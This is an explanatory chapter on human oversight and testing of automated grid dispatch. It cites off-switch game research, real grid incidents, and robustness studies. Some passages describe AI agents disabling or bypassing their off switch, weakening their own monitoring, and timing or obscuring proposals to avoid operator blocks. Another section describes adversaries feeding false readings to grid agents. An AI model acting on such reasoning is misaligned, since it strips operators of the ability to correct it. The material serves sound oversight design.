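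Priority by need works best when it applies to particular people, but circuits are too coarse for that. If one oxygen patient lives on each of the island's five circuits, keeping power on for all five patients leaves the operator no circuit to cut. Smart meters can switch off single homes, but Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Skibell and Lee that the system behind them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day and that the 2021 crisis would have needed millions. Until operators can switch that many homes individually, larger batteries would protect the five patients under any of the sharing rules.

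## Human override

*Override* is a person's power to stop, change or replace an automated decision in time to affect the outcome. A dispatcher may have information that the agent lacks, whatever rule the agent uses to share out a shortage. If a neighbour phones to say that an oxygen patient's battery is running out, the dispatcher needs a way to change the next round of power cuts before it starts.

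Suppose the agent that runs the island grid plans to switch off plant C at 2 pm. An operator who only watches the plan on a screen is *monitoring* it. Under *prior approval*, C stays on until the operator agrees to the change. With an *override*, the agent goes ahead unless the operator steps in. If the operator is busy or asleep, C therefore stays on under prior approval but goes off under an override. A *shutdown* stops all the agent's decisions, including the good ones. In *manual running*, people set the output of all three plants themselves.

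### What an override needs

To keep C on, the island's operator needs authority. The owners have to let the operator decide without phoning first, and the software has to carry out the decision.

The operator also needs to know what the agent is going to do and what it may have missed, such as an unusual vibration at a plant. Shenzhen's dispatchers cannot overrule the Lingxi model when it filters out an alarm, because they never see the alarm. Some AI agents have weakened their own monitoring, so at least part of this information should come from instruments the agent cannot alter.

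*Time* is often the hardest condition to meet. C takes three hours to start, so an operator who spots trouble in A ten minutes ahead can do almost nothing if the agent has already switched C off. In Spain, staff had to connect shunt reactors by hand during a collapse that took seconds.

Finally, people need a fallback they can still operate. On the island, this could be a card on the wall that reads "A at 80 MW, B at 10, C at 10" and staff who have practised using it, but a national grid needs a far more extensive fallback.

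An override fails if any of these is missing. For example, a law that requires human oversight can provide authority, but it can't shorten the time a plant takes to start.

### Why switching off the controller is not enough

Stopping a grid's dispatch software can be dangerous because demand keeps changing, whereas a factory robot usually becomes harmless when someone cuts its power. Suppose a shutdown freezes the island's plants at their last settings, with A at 80 MW and B at 20 MW. If demand then rises to 110 MW, production is 10 MW short. Automatic controls on the plants may cover a small gap for a while, but if the gap is larger or lasts longer, someone has to raise B's output before protection systems start cutting off customers.

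Other networks have similar problems. Routing software that stops at noon, for example, leaves drivers on the road with half a plan.

Designers therefore have to specify what happens after the agent stops, including what takes over and how the agent returns to service. On the island, a sensible stop would leave C running, switch dispatch to the rule "fill the cheapest plant first", and alert the operator.

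### The off-switch game

Even if the fallback is good, an agent that can change its own controls may have a reason to stop people from using it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model with five premises to work out when an agent would leave its off switch alone.

1. The agent wants whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure how good its proposed action would be.
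2. The agent can bypass the person and act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.
3. If the agent waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Switching off is worth zero. Acting is worth some amount U, which may be positive or negative.
5. The person knows U and switches the agent off only when U is negative.

Under these premises, waiting is never worse for the agent than its other options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the person will block bad actions and allow good ones. The agent learns what is best from the person's decision.

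In the island example, the agent's proposed action is to leave C off for an hour, and switching the agent off means falling back to keeping C on. Leaving C off saves $500 an hour in fuel. If plant A fails about once in 5,000 hours, leaving C off also costs an average of $240 an hour in outages, so an agent that acts alone gains $260 an hour on average.

A perfect operator blocks the decision only in the hours when A will fail. This avoids the outages and keeps almost all the fuel savings, so the average gain rises to about $500. The override is worth $240 an hour, so an agent that pursues the owners' interests has good reason to preserve it.

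The arithmetic is the same whether the agent is unsure what the person wants, as in the original game, or unsure whether a plant will fail, as on the island. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that understood people's wishes perfectly could still make a disastrous choice if it lacked a fact those people knew.

The zero in the fourth premise stands for a working fallback, which matters more for grids. If switching off the agent meant losing control of all three plants, the operator would hardly ever be right to do it.

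### How good the operator has to be

No real operator can foresee every failure, especially the three hours ahead that C needs. Suppose the operator catches a share h of the failures and wrongly blocks a share f of the good decisions. Then:

average gain per hour = $500 × (1 − f) − $240 × (1 − h)

| Operator | Failures caught | Good decisions blocked | Average gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, agent acts alone | 0% | 0% | $260 |
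| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $500 |
| Fallible, rarely intervenes | 50% | 10% | $330 |
| Fallible, intervenes more | 50% | 24% | $260 |
| Fallible, intervenes often | 50% | 40% | $180 |
| Blocks one decision in ten at random | 10% | 10% | $234 |

An operator who catches half the failures helps only if they block fewer than about 24% of good decisions. The result of the off-switch game therefore depends on the operator's judgement.

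It also depends on the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is certain A can't fail will value leaving C off at $500 every hour and treat every block as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no uncertainty has reason to defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. Sometimes it is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

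High confidence has a similar but weaker effect. If A failed only once in 50,000 hours, the override could save at most $24 an hour. The operator who catches half the failures could then block only about 2.4% of good decisions before doing more harm than good.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the model so that the agent has to estimate people's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is fully rational, the agent still never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, only an uncertain agent leaves the switch alone, and uncertainty isn't always enough. The island's agent, for example, is uncertain whether A will fail but would still do better to bypass the operator who blocks 40% of good decisions.

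Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes random errors, but rarely when the stakes are high. This assumption seems optimistic for a control room, where the most expensive failures are often the least familiar to operators.

Another problem is that the agent judges the override by its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose A fails once in 2,000 hours, but the agent still uses an estimate of once in 5,000. Leaving C off then loses $100 an hour on average. The operator who catches half the failures and blocks 24% of good decisions would turn that loss into a gain of $80 an hour, but the agent would calculate that this operator adds nothing. The owners should therefore not let the agent decide whether people can override it.

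The game describes incentives, but it does not apply to all the software that runs networks. A classical optimiser won't disable its off switch, because nothing in its formula refers to one. The concern is greater for a language-model agent that can edit settings and permissions, or for a learned policy whose training let it influence when people intervened.

### Australia suspends its electricity market

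In June 2022 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had to override its dispatch software for days on the grid that serves eastern and southern Australia. The case shows how hard an override can be even when the software, here a classical optimiser, has no incentive to resist.

Coal and gas had become very expensive, and the weather was unusually cold. By 14 June, breakdowns and maintenance had taken large plants offline, with capacity equal to about 20% of peak winter demand, according to AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022). The market's rules cap prices at 300 Australian dollars per MWh once they have averaged more than about $674 over a week. The cap took effect in Queensland on 12 June and in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia the next evening.

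Generators then withdrew much of their capacity from the market. The Australian Energy Council, a trade body for energy companies, argues in its *AEMO Market Suspension Report* that they had no choice. Thousands of megawatts of capacity cost more than $300 per MWh to run. Also, a plant that is short of coal can normally raise its price so that the software uses other plants first. Under the cap, the Council says, the software kept running these plants too hard no matter how high their owners bid.

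The energy regulator at first suggested that generators might have withdrawn to collect more compensation. The Council has an interest in rejecting that explanation, but AEMO's report also links the withdrawals to capped prices and high costs, and describes power stations with very low coal stocks. The report does not establish each owner's motive.

AEMO used its legal power to order plants to run, and on 15 June its orders covered nearly 5,000 MW. Staff asked generators how much fuel they had, worked out a schedule largely by hand, and entered it into the dispatch software as constraints. They sometimes had to plan two days ahead, and once used extra coal because they expected little wind the next day and much more the day after.

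The software often could not satisfy all the constraints at once. When an automatic procedure fails to resolve such a conflict, staff have to resolve it by hand to establish a price. This normally happens once or twice a year, but it happened in around 200 five-minute intervals in three days, nearly a quarter of the total. AEMO could not keep up and suspended the market just after 2 pm on 15 June.

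During the suspension, AEMO replaced the market's prices with a published schedule, but it still needed the dispatch software to send instructions to plants. Staff had the authority to override the software, but they found that it would breach the limits they had set on individual plants if that was necessary to relieve an overloaded line or a shortage of reserves. From about 16 June they mostly used a different kind of constraint, which the software treated as binding. It was designed for plants that can't follow instructions, and it held each plant at its current output.

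AEMO's staff were also short of time and information. On the morning of 13 June, power flowing into Queensland exceeded the secure limit for about an hour, twice the 30 minutes the rules allow. AEMO had begun at 6 am to order more plants to run, but many did not increase their output until almost 7 am. The Australian Energy Council blames the breach solely on the inaccuracy of manual orders. AEMO says the breach lasted as long as it did because plants took time to increase their output, and also points to the sudden loss of offered capacity, which it could not forecast. Later, the forecasting systems issued misleading warnings of shortages because they did not account for all the capacity staff were arranging by hand.

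AEMO estimates that without its orders and other emergency measures, it would have faced shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand. This is AEMO's assessment of its own work, but it cut off no customers against their will, which supports its view that the intervention succeeded.

The suspension also allowed the price cap to end. The cap depended on a weekly average of uncapped prices, which stayed extremely high because generators had withdrawn. During the suspension, AEMO calculated the average from the much lower scheduled prices instead, so the average gradually fell.

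AEMO tested normal pricing alongside the suspended market for 24 hours, restored it on 23 June, and waited more than a day before ending the suspension on 24 June. On the first morning, a software error set the published prices for some grid services to zero. Staff corrected many of those prices, but AEMO later acknowledged that staff had not followed the prescribed procedure. Returning control to software carries risks too, so people need to be able to intervene again.

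### Why Britain's control room passes over cheap batteries

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) measures how often its control room does not choose the cheapest option. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a *skip* as paying for an adjustment to supply or demand when the control room could have used a cheaper one. The *skip rate* is the skipped energy as a share of the energy that was cheap enough to use.

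In July 2026 the control room skipped 241 gigawatt-hours (GWh) out of 615, a rate of 39%. The rate for batteries was about 44%, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

These figures were a break in a long improvement in skip rates. The overall rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the battery rate averaged 49% in the first half of 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026.

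Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) found that batteries offered NESO's control room more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as in summer 2025, but the control room bought almost the same amount. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* reports that NESO accepted only 5% of competitively priced battery offers in August, by Modo's own measure, which differs from the official skip rate.

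Battery owners have complained about this for years. In 2023 a trade body wrote an open letter about an average skip rate of 80% for large batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023), though NESO says its current method can't calculate figures from before December 2024. Owners argue that skips raise costs. If a battery offers power at £80 per MWh and the control room pays a gas plant £100 instead, customers pay £20 more per MWh than necessary, and the battery earns nothing. Repeated skips also make new batteries a worse investment. Balancing the grid cost £302 million in July, although much of that was unrelated to skips.

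The engineers reply that taking the cheapest offer at each moment may not be the cheapest way to run the grid. Suppose the grid needs one megawatt-hour at 5 pm and another at 6 pm, and the battery can supply only one of them. The battery's price is £80 in either hour, while the alternative is gas at £100 at 5 pm and a £300 offer at 6 pm. Using the battery first costs £80 + £300 = £380. Saving it until 6 pm costs £100 + £80 = £180. NESO's method assesses each five-minute period separately, so it would count the cheaper plan as a skip.

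Holding batteries back isn't always useful. NESO says the high rates in June and July may have occurred because the control room committed slower plants early, kept batteries for later, and then skipped the batteries when conditions changed. Better information should help, and battery owners had until 5 November 2026 to start reporting how much energy their batteries could deliver or absorb.

Engineers may also skip a battery because of its location. Where the wind is strong and the lines out of an area are full, the battery's owner may keep trying to sell power, and the control room has to reduce its output again and again. Engineers may instead choose an action that costs more now but less over the whole period of congestion. In its *Repetitive Re Trading Policy Paper* (2026), the energy regulator Ofgem agrees that market signals sometimes lead storage owners to make congestion worse.

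The skip rate, however, is a poor measure of human overrides. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* tested 25 possible causes of skips. Those with a strong effect included duties to help steady the grid's frequency, contracts to provide reserves, and the division of the grid into zones, where the control room accepts a costlier offer in one zone while a cheaper one is available in another. Individual operators' decisions had only a weak effect. NESO warns that this part of the analysis has clear limitations and that the causes interact in complicated ways. Still, the result suggests that replacing the engineers with software would not remove most skips.

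### When every override counts as a loss

In February 2026 NESO set a target of a 30% average skip rate for January to June (Dyke, 2026, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*). The actual average was 31%. NESO has also given its engineers training to help avoid skips and a tool that shows when they occur. These are reasonable ways to reduce waste, but an engineer judged by the skip rate alone has a reason to use the battery at 5 pm even if it will be worth far more at 6 pm. Dyke writes that the work was "never about chasing a metric", and NESO accepts that some skips are unavoidable, which should reduce the pressure.

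The incentive can be much stronger when an override protects against a rare event. Suppose plant C is running and the agent is about to switch it off, but the operator hears A vibrating. When A vibrates like this, it has a one-in-100 chance of failing in the next hour. Keeping C on for that hour costs $500 and avoids an expected loss of $12,000, so the operator should override the agent.

In 99 cases out of 100, A will keep running and the $500 the operator spent will appear wasted in the accounts. If a monthly report counts each of these overrides as a loss, almost every correct decision will be recorded as a mistake. Yet over 100 such overrides, the operator spends $50,000 and avoids, on average, one outage costing $1.2 million. An operator whose bonus depends on the monthly report would soon stop intervening.

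The same scoring can affect an agent with a learned policy. If the agent loses reward whenever an operator blocks it, it can raise its score by proposing better actions, but also by making proposals when the operator is busy or by describing them less clearly. Without the penalty, the agent may have little reason to avoid proposals that deserve a block.

A fairer score for operators would be based on what they knew at the time. On the island, the owners could record the operator's reasons for each override, such as the vibration and the one-in-100 estimate, then check over many cases whether A failed about as often as the operator expected. An operator who intervened without good reason would still score badly.

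Human override depends on staff recording problems openly. NESO, Britain's grid operator, has withheld its June figures on frequency and voltage problems until an outside investigation and a review by Ofgem are complete. The investigation found no evidence that NESO told staff to suppress records during the June heatwave, but Ofgem was still examining whether workplace culture or concern for reputation had affected operations (EconoTimes, 2026, *Britain's Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records*). In November a report found serious failings in NESO's governance and culture (Prickett, 2026, *Governance and culture failings at UK power grid operator*). The chief executive, Fintan Slye, resigned in December (Young, 2026, *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership*).

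### Automation bias and fading skills

Operators can also fail to intervene because they trust the software too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or miss a problem it did not flag, when other available evidence should have led to a different decision.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias with students in a simulated flying task. Students who had a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. The experiment shows that the bias exists, but students in a simulator are weak evidence of how often trained dispatchers make the same mistakes.

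Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that operators who mostly watch a machine get worse at running the plant by hand, because skills fade when people don't use them. Yet the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, which is when operators need more skill than usual.

Evidence from the two grid operators is only indirect. NESO found a weak relationship between an engineer's total experience and skips. The relationship was moderate for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, but having fewer shifts also makes the result less reliable, and a skip is not necessarily an error. AEMO did not report that its staff had lost skills, but it recommended that market participants keep training their operators for rare conditions, such as price caps and suspensions, that they seldom get to practise in normal work.

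On the island, automation bias reduces the share of failures that the operator catches. If that share falls from 50% to 10%, the operator must block fewer than 5% of good decisions to do more good than harm. An operator who approves everything catches no failures and blocks no good decisions, so the average gain is $260 an hour, the same as with no operator. The owners might not notice, because fuel costs would be low until A failed.

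Adding simulated faults to training sessions could show how many the operator catches. Asking operators to decide what they would do before they see the agent's proposal may help keep their judgement independent.

Practising on the real grid costs only a little more. If staff ran the island's grid by hand for one hour a month, with C on as a precaution, the extra fuel would cost $6,000 a year. Leaving C off the rest of the time gains the owners nearly $2.3 million a year on average.

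## Checking the specification and the agent

Practice at running the system manually helps operators after an agent has made a mistake, but the owners would rather find the mistake before the agent takes over. It could be in the *specification* (the objective, the constraints and any written rules) or in how the agent carries it out. *Validation* means checking that the specification describes what people want, and *verification* means checking that the agent meets it.

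Suppose the island's owners specify only that the agent must meet all demand at the lowest fuel cost each hour. An agent that always leaves plant C off will pass every verification test, because C is never part of the cheapest schedule. But if plant A fails about once in 2,000 hours, leaving C off costs the owners an average of $100 an hour. An agent with a fault that kept C running would fail the tests but save them money. The owners therefore can't learn from these tests, however many they run, whether they specified the right objective.

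### What Louisville asked for

On 9 August 2023 the public school district of Louisville, Kentucky, launched bus routes designed by optimisation software. The district was short of drivers, and Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the district wanted a network that could carry more than 60,000 children with just over 600 drivers. The last child got home just before 10 pm that day. The software was not an AI agent, but the district's difficulty in specifying what it wanted could also arise with one.

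Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit that the district commissioned, reproduces the exchange that set the specification. The district told AlphaRoute, the company designing the routes, that its main objective was more efficiency "in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute changed this to "reduce bus count" and some rules about start times, and kept crowding and ride length only as limits. Several other assumptions also changed.

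| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60-minute target, already extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

The district itself wrote the question marks, probably because whoever answered did not know the figures in use. WHAS11, a Louisville television station, reported that the audit faulted AlphaRoute for failing to ask essential questions and the district for not demanding clear answers.

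A bus that picks up six children at each of ten stops needs 20 minutes for loading by the district's figures and 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's. If the district's figures were right, a driver with three such runs and no slack in AlphaRoute's timetable would finish 30 minutes late. A program that checked the timetable against the 30-second assumption would have found nothing wrong.

The number of buses also left out things people cared about. Children who depend on school breakfast can't eat it in the cafeteria if they arrive five minutes before the bell. The fleet's mileage was 45% higher in December 2023 than a year earlier, although Prismatic Services notes that part of the rise could be due to pupils who kept places at their old schools.

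### Testing the specification before the agent

One way to find such omissions is to replay past crises. The owners feed the records of a real emergency to the agent hour by hour, including only the information people had at the time, and examine its decisions. Where the specification is a formula, an exact solver should make the decisions instead. If the solver leaves C off, and South loses power for three hours when A fails, the owners know that the fault is in the specification.

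If California's grid operator had replayed an old shortage after changing its market software in 2014, it might have found, six years before customers lost power, that the new version maintained exports while leaving a gap in supply at home. But a replay can include only the kinds of crisis that have already happened or that somebody thinks to invent. Whoever runs it also has to guess how other people would have reacted to different decisions. For example, Australian generators withdrew capacity when a price cap took effect, so a replay without the cap would need an assumption about what they would have offered instead.

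Ordinary records are useful too. Louisville's planners assigned buses according to how many pupils were eligible to ride, because the district did not regularly count how many rode. One official told the auditors that the district relied on "gut feeling". Staff had told the school board that buses carried about 70% of pupils, while state figures for 2022–23 implied 53%. Both figures are uncertain, but counting riders for a week would have been an easy way to check an assumption that affected every route.

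A second method is to work out the price that an agent implicitly puts on something. The owners show it the same situation repeatedly, changing only one number, such as the extra cost of running C. Suppose it starts C when that cost is $150 an hour or less. C adds 60 MW of running spare capacity, so the agent acts as though each megawatt were worth $2.50 an hour. If A fails once in 5,000 hours and each failure loses 120 MWh, the $150 threshold implies a value of lost load of $6,250 per MWh. If the owners intended $10,000, they now know that something is wrong. If the agent never starts C, even when running it costs nothing extra, its implicit price for spare capacity is zero.

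This reading depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its values. An agent that thought A failed only once in 8,000 hours would also switch at $150 if it valued lost load at $10,000. The owners can separate the two by stating the failure rate in the test and then varying it. They also need to run a language-model agent many times at each price, since the supply-chain agents placed very different orders in identical games. The result may be a range, with the agent starting C in most runs at $100 and in few at $200.

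The owners can also ask the people affected to judge sample decisions. Residents of North and South don't need to understand alpha-fairness to say what they think of a plan that cuts off South for three hours and leaves North fully supplied. They should see the alternatives and the drawbacks of each, without knowing which one the agent chose, and the sample should include the rare cases where the stakes are highest. Each district may prefer the plan that favours it, but the owners will still learn which choices are disputed before the agent makes them automatically.

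Louisville took this step too late. According to Prismatic Services, the district kept its transport department out of most of the route planning. In January 2023 the few staff involved received start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but no figures for how many pupils would have longer rides. When school principals saw the routes, 77% had major concerns, and more than half of them did not see the routes until August.

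### Feeding a grid agent false readings

Verification starts from a specification that the owners accept. Much of the verification is simple for a classical optimiser, because a short program can check each schedule against each constraint. Engineers cannot inspect a learned policy that way, so they have to test how it behaves, including when it receives wrong information.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes a set of measures for agents that relieve overloaded power lines. The researchers tested one learned agent on a simulated grid with 14 buses, the junctions where lines, plants or customers connect. Each run lasted up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days, and the results are averages over 35 runs. The researchers altered the readings that the agent received in three ways but left the grid unchanged.

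- *Random errors* imitated faulty meters. At each step there was a set chance of a new error, which either replaced one reading with zero or multiplied it by a random factor, and lasted 30 minutes on average.
- *Small deliberate errors* changed readings at every step by up to 10%, in whatever direction made the agent's best action look worse. The researchers chose 10% because earlier work found that the usual checks on grid data miss errors of that size.
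- *A learned attacker* trained on the simulator to find the most damaging moments. It could blank out or inflate up to three readings, or apply the small errors only when they would do most harm.

The robustness measures compare each disturbed run with an undisturbed one. They include the total reward, the time until the grid fails, and the reward per action, which falls if the agent keeps switching equipment for no benefit. Under random and small deliberate errors, reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal, but random errors made the agent take many more actions for the same reward. With the learned attacker, all three measures fell below 30%.

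The attacker needed to change only about 53 of every 1,000 actions to do this. Random errors at every step changed 34 of every 1,000 and did far less damage, so the timing of bad decisions evidently matters more than their number. This agent would have done well in a test that used only random faults.

For resilience, the researchers measured how far the agent's reward fell after a disturbance and how long it took to recover. The learned attacker caused the fewest separate dips in reward per 1,000 steps, and its deepest dips were shallower than those from the other attacks, even though the grid survived for less than 30% of the usual time. Using the number of dips as the pass mark would therefore rank the worst attack as the least serious.

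Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for passing, which they leave to future work with the people who would rely on the agent. The measures can therefore be used to compare two agents, or two versions of one, but not to certify that either is safe to use. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no method for measuring robustness, and the researchers set out to provide one.

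### What a runtime shield checks and misses

A runtime shield stays in place after testing and blocks individual actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that checks each action the agent proposes, such as disconnecting a line, by simulating the grid one step ahead. If the predicted load on any line exceeds that line's limit, the shield rejects the action and substitutes a cautious one, which in the version tested was to do nothing.

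Malik tried this on a 14-bus grid after forced line failures, in 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load, as a share of the limit | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time of the simple policy, but lines still went well over their limits. Blocking an action helps only if the substitute is safe, and after a line has failed, doing nothing can also lead to an overload. The best controller has a two-level policy that chooses broader goals, and its shield intervened only about once every four runs. The policy probably accounts for most of that result, but the test did not include the two-level policy without a shield, so this is unconfirmed.

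Results from a larger grid give less support for the shield. The simple policy without a shield also survived all 200 steps there, with a peak load of 88%, compared with 87% for the full design. The paper still contains a note about replacing its placeholder charts, so its figures deserve some caution.

Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that build up slowly. The same thing can happen on the island if, for example, C is running, demand will rise to 150 MW in two hours, and the agent proposes to switch C off. A and B can cover the next hour, so a shield that looks one hour ahead approves. An hour later it detects the shortage, but C now needs three hours to start, and the island is 10 MW short for two of those hours.

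A shield also enforces only the constraints it is given. Malik's shield checks line loads and whether part of the grid would be cut off, but the paper describes no check on voltage, which was central to the Iberian blackout. On the island, choosing between two possible shields is a matter of validation. A shield that tests whether supply equals demand will let the agent switch C off, but one that tests N-1 security will block this because B alone can't replace A.

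### Comparing learned policies with the best possible plan

Comparing an agent's plan with the best possible one shows how much better the agent could have done, which getting through a simulation does not. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison on nine planning problems from energy, manufacturing and supply chains. Most have no random events and are small enough for a classical solver to find the best plan that breaks no constraint. The researchers then trained policies with eight "safe" learning algorithms, which measure broken constraints separately instead of including them in the reward.

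They count a problem as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a policy comes within 35% of the best reward and keeps its violation score below 25. This standard is lenient. It allows a nonzero violation score, and on the island a schedule costing 35% more than the cheapest comes to $3,510 an hour, so an agent could run C for no reason and still pass on cost.

At least one algorithm met the standard on managing stock in a supply chain, scheduling five power plants over a day, running batteries on a small grid, and planning maintenance. None met it on blending raw materials or on two factory scheduling problems. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures partly to on/off choices, where a slight change in a decision can make the whole plan impossible.

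Good scores in training also did not reliably predict performance in evaluation. On every problem that some algorithm solved, at least one algorithm's reward or violations differed by more than 30% between the end of training and the evaluation. An owner should therefore ask for results from separate evaluation runs.

The solver found the best plan and kept every constraint in the benchmark, so it is unclear why anyone would need a learned policy for problems of this size. The case for learned policies is stronger when a problem is too large or uncertain for a solver to finish in time. But nobody knows the best answer to those problems, so a policy's plan can't be checked against it.

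### How many clean runs are enough

Even a perfect record in testing may prove little about rare failures. Suppose an agent fails in a share p of trials and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which is about 0.05 when np is 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

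| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Malik's best controller passed all 20 stress tests, but its true failure rate could still be one in eight. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. At one trial per real day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years.

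Even one bad decision in 10,000 may be too many. An agent that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so ten or eleven of them would be bad.

The calculation is also easy to misuse. Steps within one run are not independent, because each starts from the state the previous one left, so a 28-day simulation with 8,064 steps is closer to one trial than to 8,064 trials. The count should also restart when the agent's model or instructions change, because the result is a different agent. If dangerous conditions occur on one day in 1,000, then 30,000 ordinary days include only about 30 dangerous ones. If the agent handles all 30 without failing, that shows only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of dangerous days. Testers therefore need to create far more dangerous days than would occur naturally.

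### When every trial shares the same error

Only a simulator can supply 30,000 trials quickly, and simulated trials are independent only if the simulator is right. If its programmers assumed that C starts in one hour instead of three, every trial contains that mistake. The agent may look safe in all of them and still black out the island the first time conditions are bad.

More trials can't reduce this risk. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator has a flaw that hides a real failure rate of 1 in 100, the expected failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, or five times the target, even after a million clean runs. After enough runs, checking the simulator is more useful than running it again.

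The problem can spread because researchers share simulators. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* recommends open ones such as Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for air traffic. Sharing makes results comparable, but two agents that pass in Grid2Op may both succeed because of the same simplification. Both grid agents described above ran in Grid2Op. Malik's shield also made its predictions with the simulator's model of the grid, so the test could not show what happens when a shield's model is wrong.

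Testers can vary the assumptions they are least sure of, repeat the trials in a simulator that a different team built, and compare simulated events with recorded ones. They can also use real equipment. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has a full-scale test grid that handles up to 138 kilovolts, and plans to test AI products on it in a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience. The laboratory's announcement of the programme, *TAIGR*, lists dangers including plausible but wrong recommendations and attacks that alter an AI system's data. At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate such risks.

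The programme is modelled on an existing government scheme that tests industrial control systems for security flaws. A related project, AMARANTH, addresses industry's concerns about safety and resilience. The announcement describes working groups that will develop test procedures, and gives no results. Participation is voluntary, so the suppliers with the most to hide may stay away. Testers also can't run 30,000 trials on a physical grid, but it is useful for exposing errors that a simulator would repeat every time.

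### Giving an agent control in stages

Some errors will appear only in use, so the owners should limit the damage an agent can do while they look for these errors. The least risky stage is *shadow mode*, in which the agent only makes recommendations while the operators run the system. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* proposes it for a wastewater plant, so that staff can judge the agent before connecting it to the controls.

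Shadow mode uses real conditions, but the operators' decisions determine what happens next, so nobody sees where the agent's own decisions would have led. It also takes a long time to capture rare events. If A fails once in 5,000 hours, a month of shadow running has only about a 13% chance of including a failure.

After that, people can approve each action. The review *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* recommends this for a first deployment, with looser supervision only after pilot or field tests.

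The group led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology has a longer-term plan for grid agents, which China Science Daily describes in three stages. In the first, specialised agents help dispatchers with demanding tasks such as forecasting, analysing accidents and handling emergencies. In the second, agents work across the control desks for demand, generation, security and the market. In the third, a hierarchy of agents coordinates dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. The group would judge agents on accuracy, speed of response, robustness, and whether people can explain and trace their decisions.

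The plan is to build trust in low-risk settings and widen the agents' authority gradually. Emergencies therefore seem an odd place to start, although advice that a dispatcher can ignore is less risky than control. The newspaper's account also includes no performance thresholds for moving an agent up a stage or back down. Without them, an agent can advance on schedule even if it has performed badly. The island's owners might write down in advance that the agent may switch C on and off without approval only after it has correctly handled 300 simulated failures of A, and that it loses this power if it ever breaks N-1 security.

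### Louisville's single launch

Louisville's school district first planned to change school start times in stages. In March 2022 its board heard that a small number of schools would move to new times that August. The district later chose a "comprehensive" launch in August 2023 instead, which combined new start times, new routes and a new system for assigning pupils to schools. When buses ran late, it was hard to tell which change was responsible.

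The timetable left little room for checks. Prismatic Services reports that the district had expected ordinary routes in March but received the final ones around 17 July, about three weeks before school began. An AlphaRoute representative told the auditors that these were meant to be only "about 80% complete". Louisville Public Media's *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024) reports that AlphaRoute's chief executive called some of the audit's findings untrue. The company's press release dated the final delivery to early July.

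Basic checks would have caught some of the errors. The routes left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 pupils who had kept places at their old schools. A program that checked whether every eligible child had a morning and an afternoon stop would have listed every child who lacked either one within minutes. Instead, staff added stops by hand, often estimating the extra time with ordinary map apps.

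AlphaRoute later blamed the delays on about 5,000 stops added after it delivered the routes. Prismatic Services replied that many of these stops corrected faults in the original plan, and its estimates for those corrections add up to roughly 5,000. But neither the company nor the district could fully explain why staff had added stops, so it remains partly unclear who was to blame.

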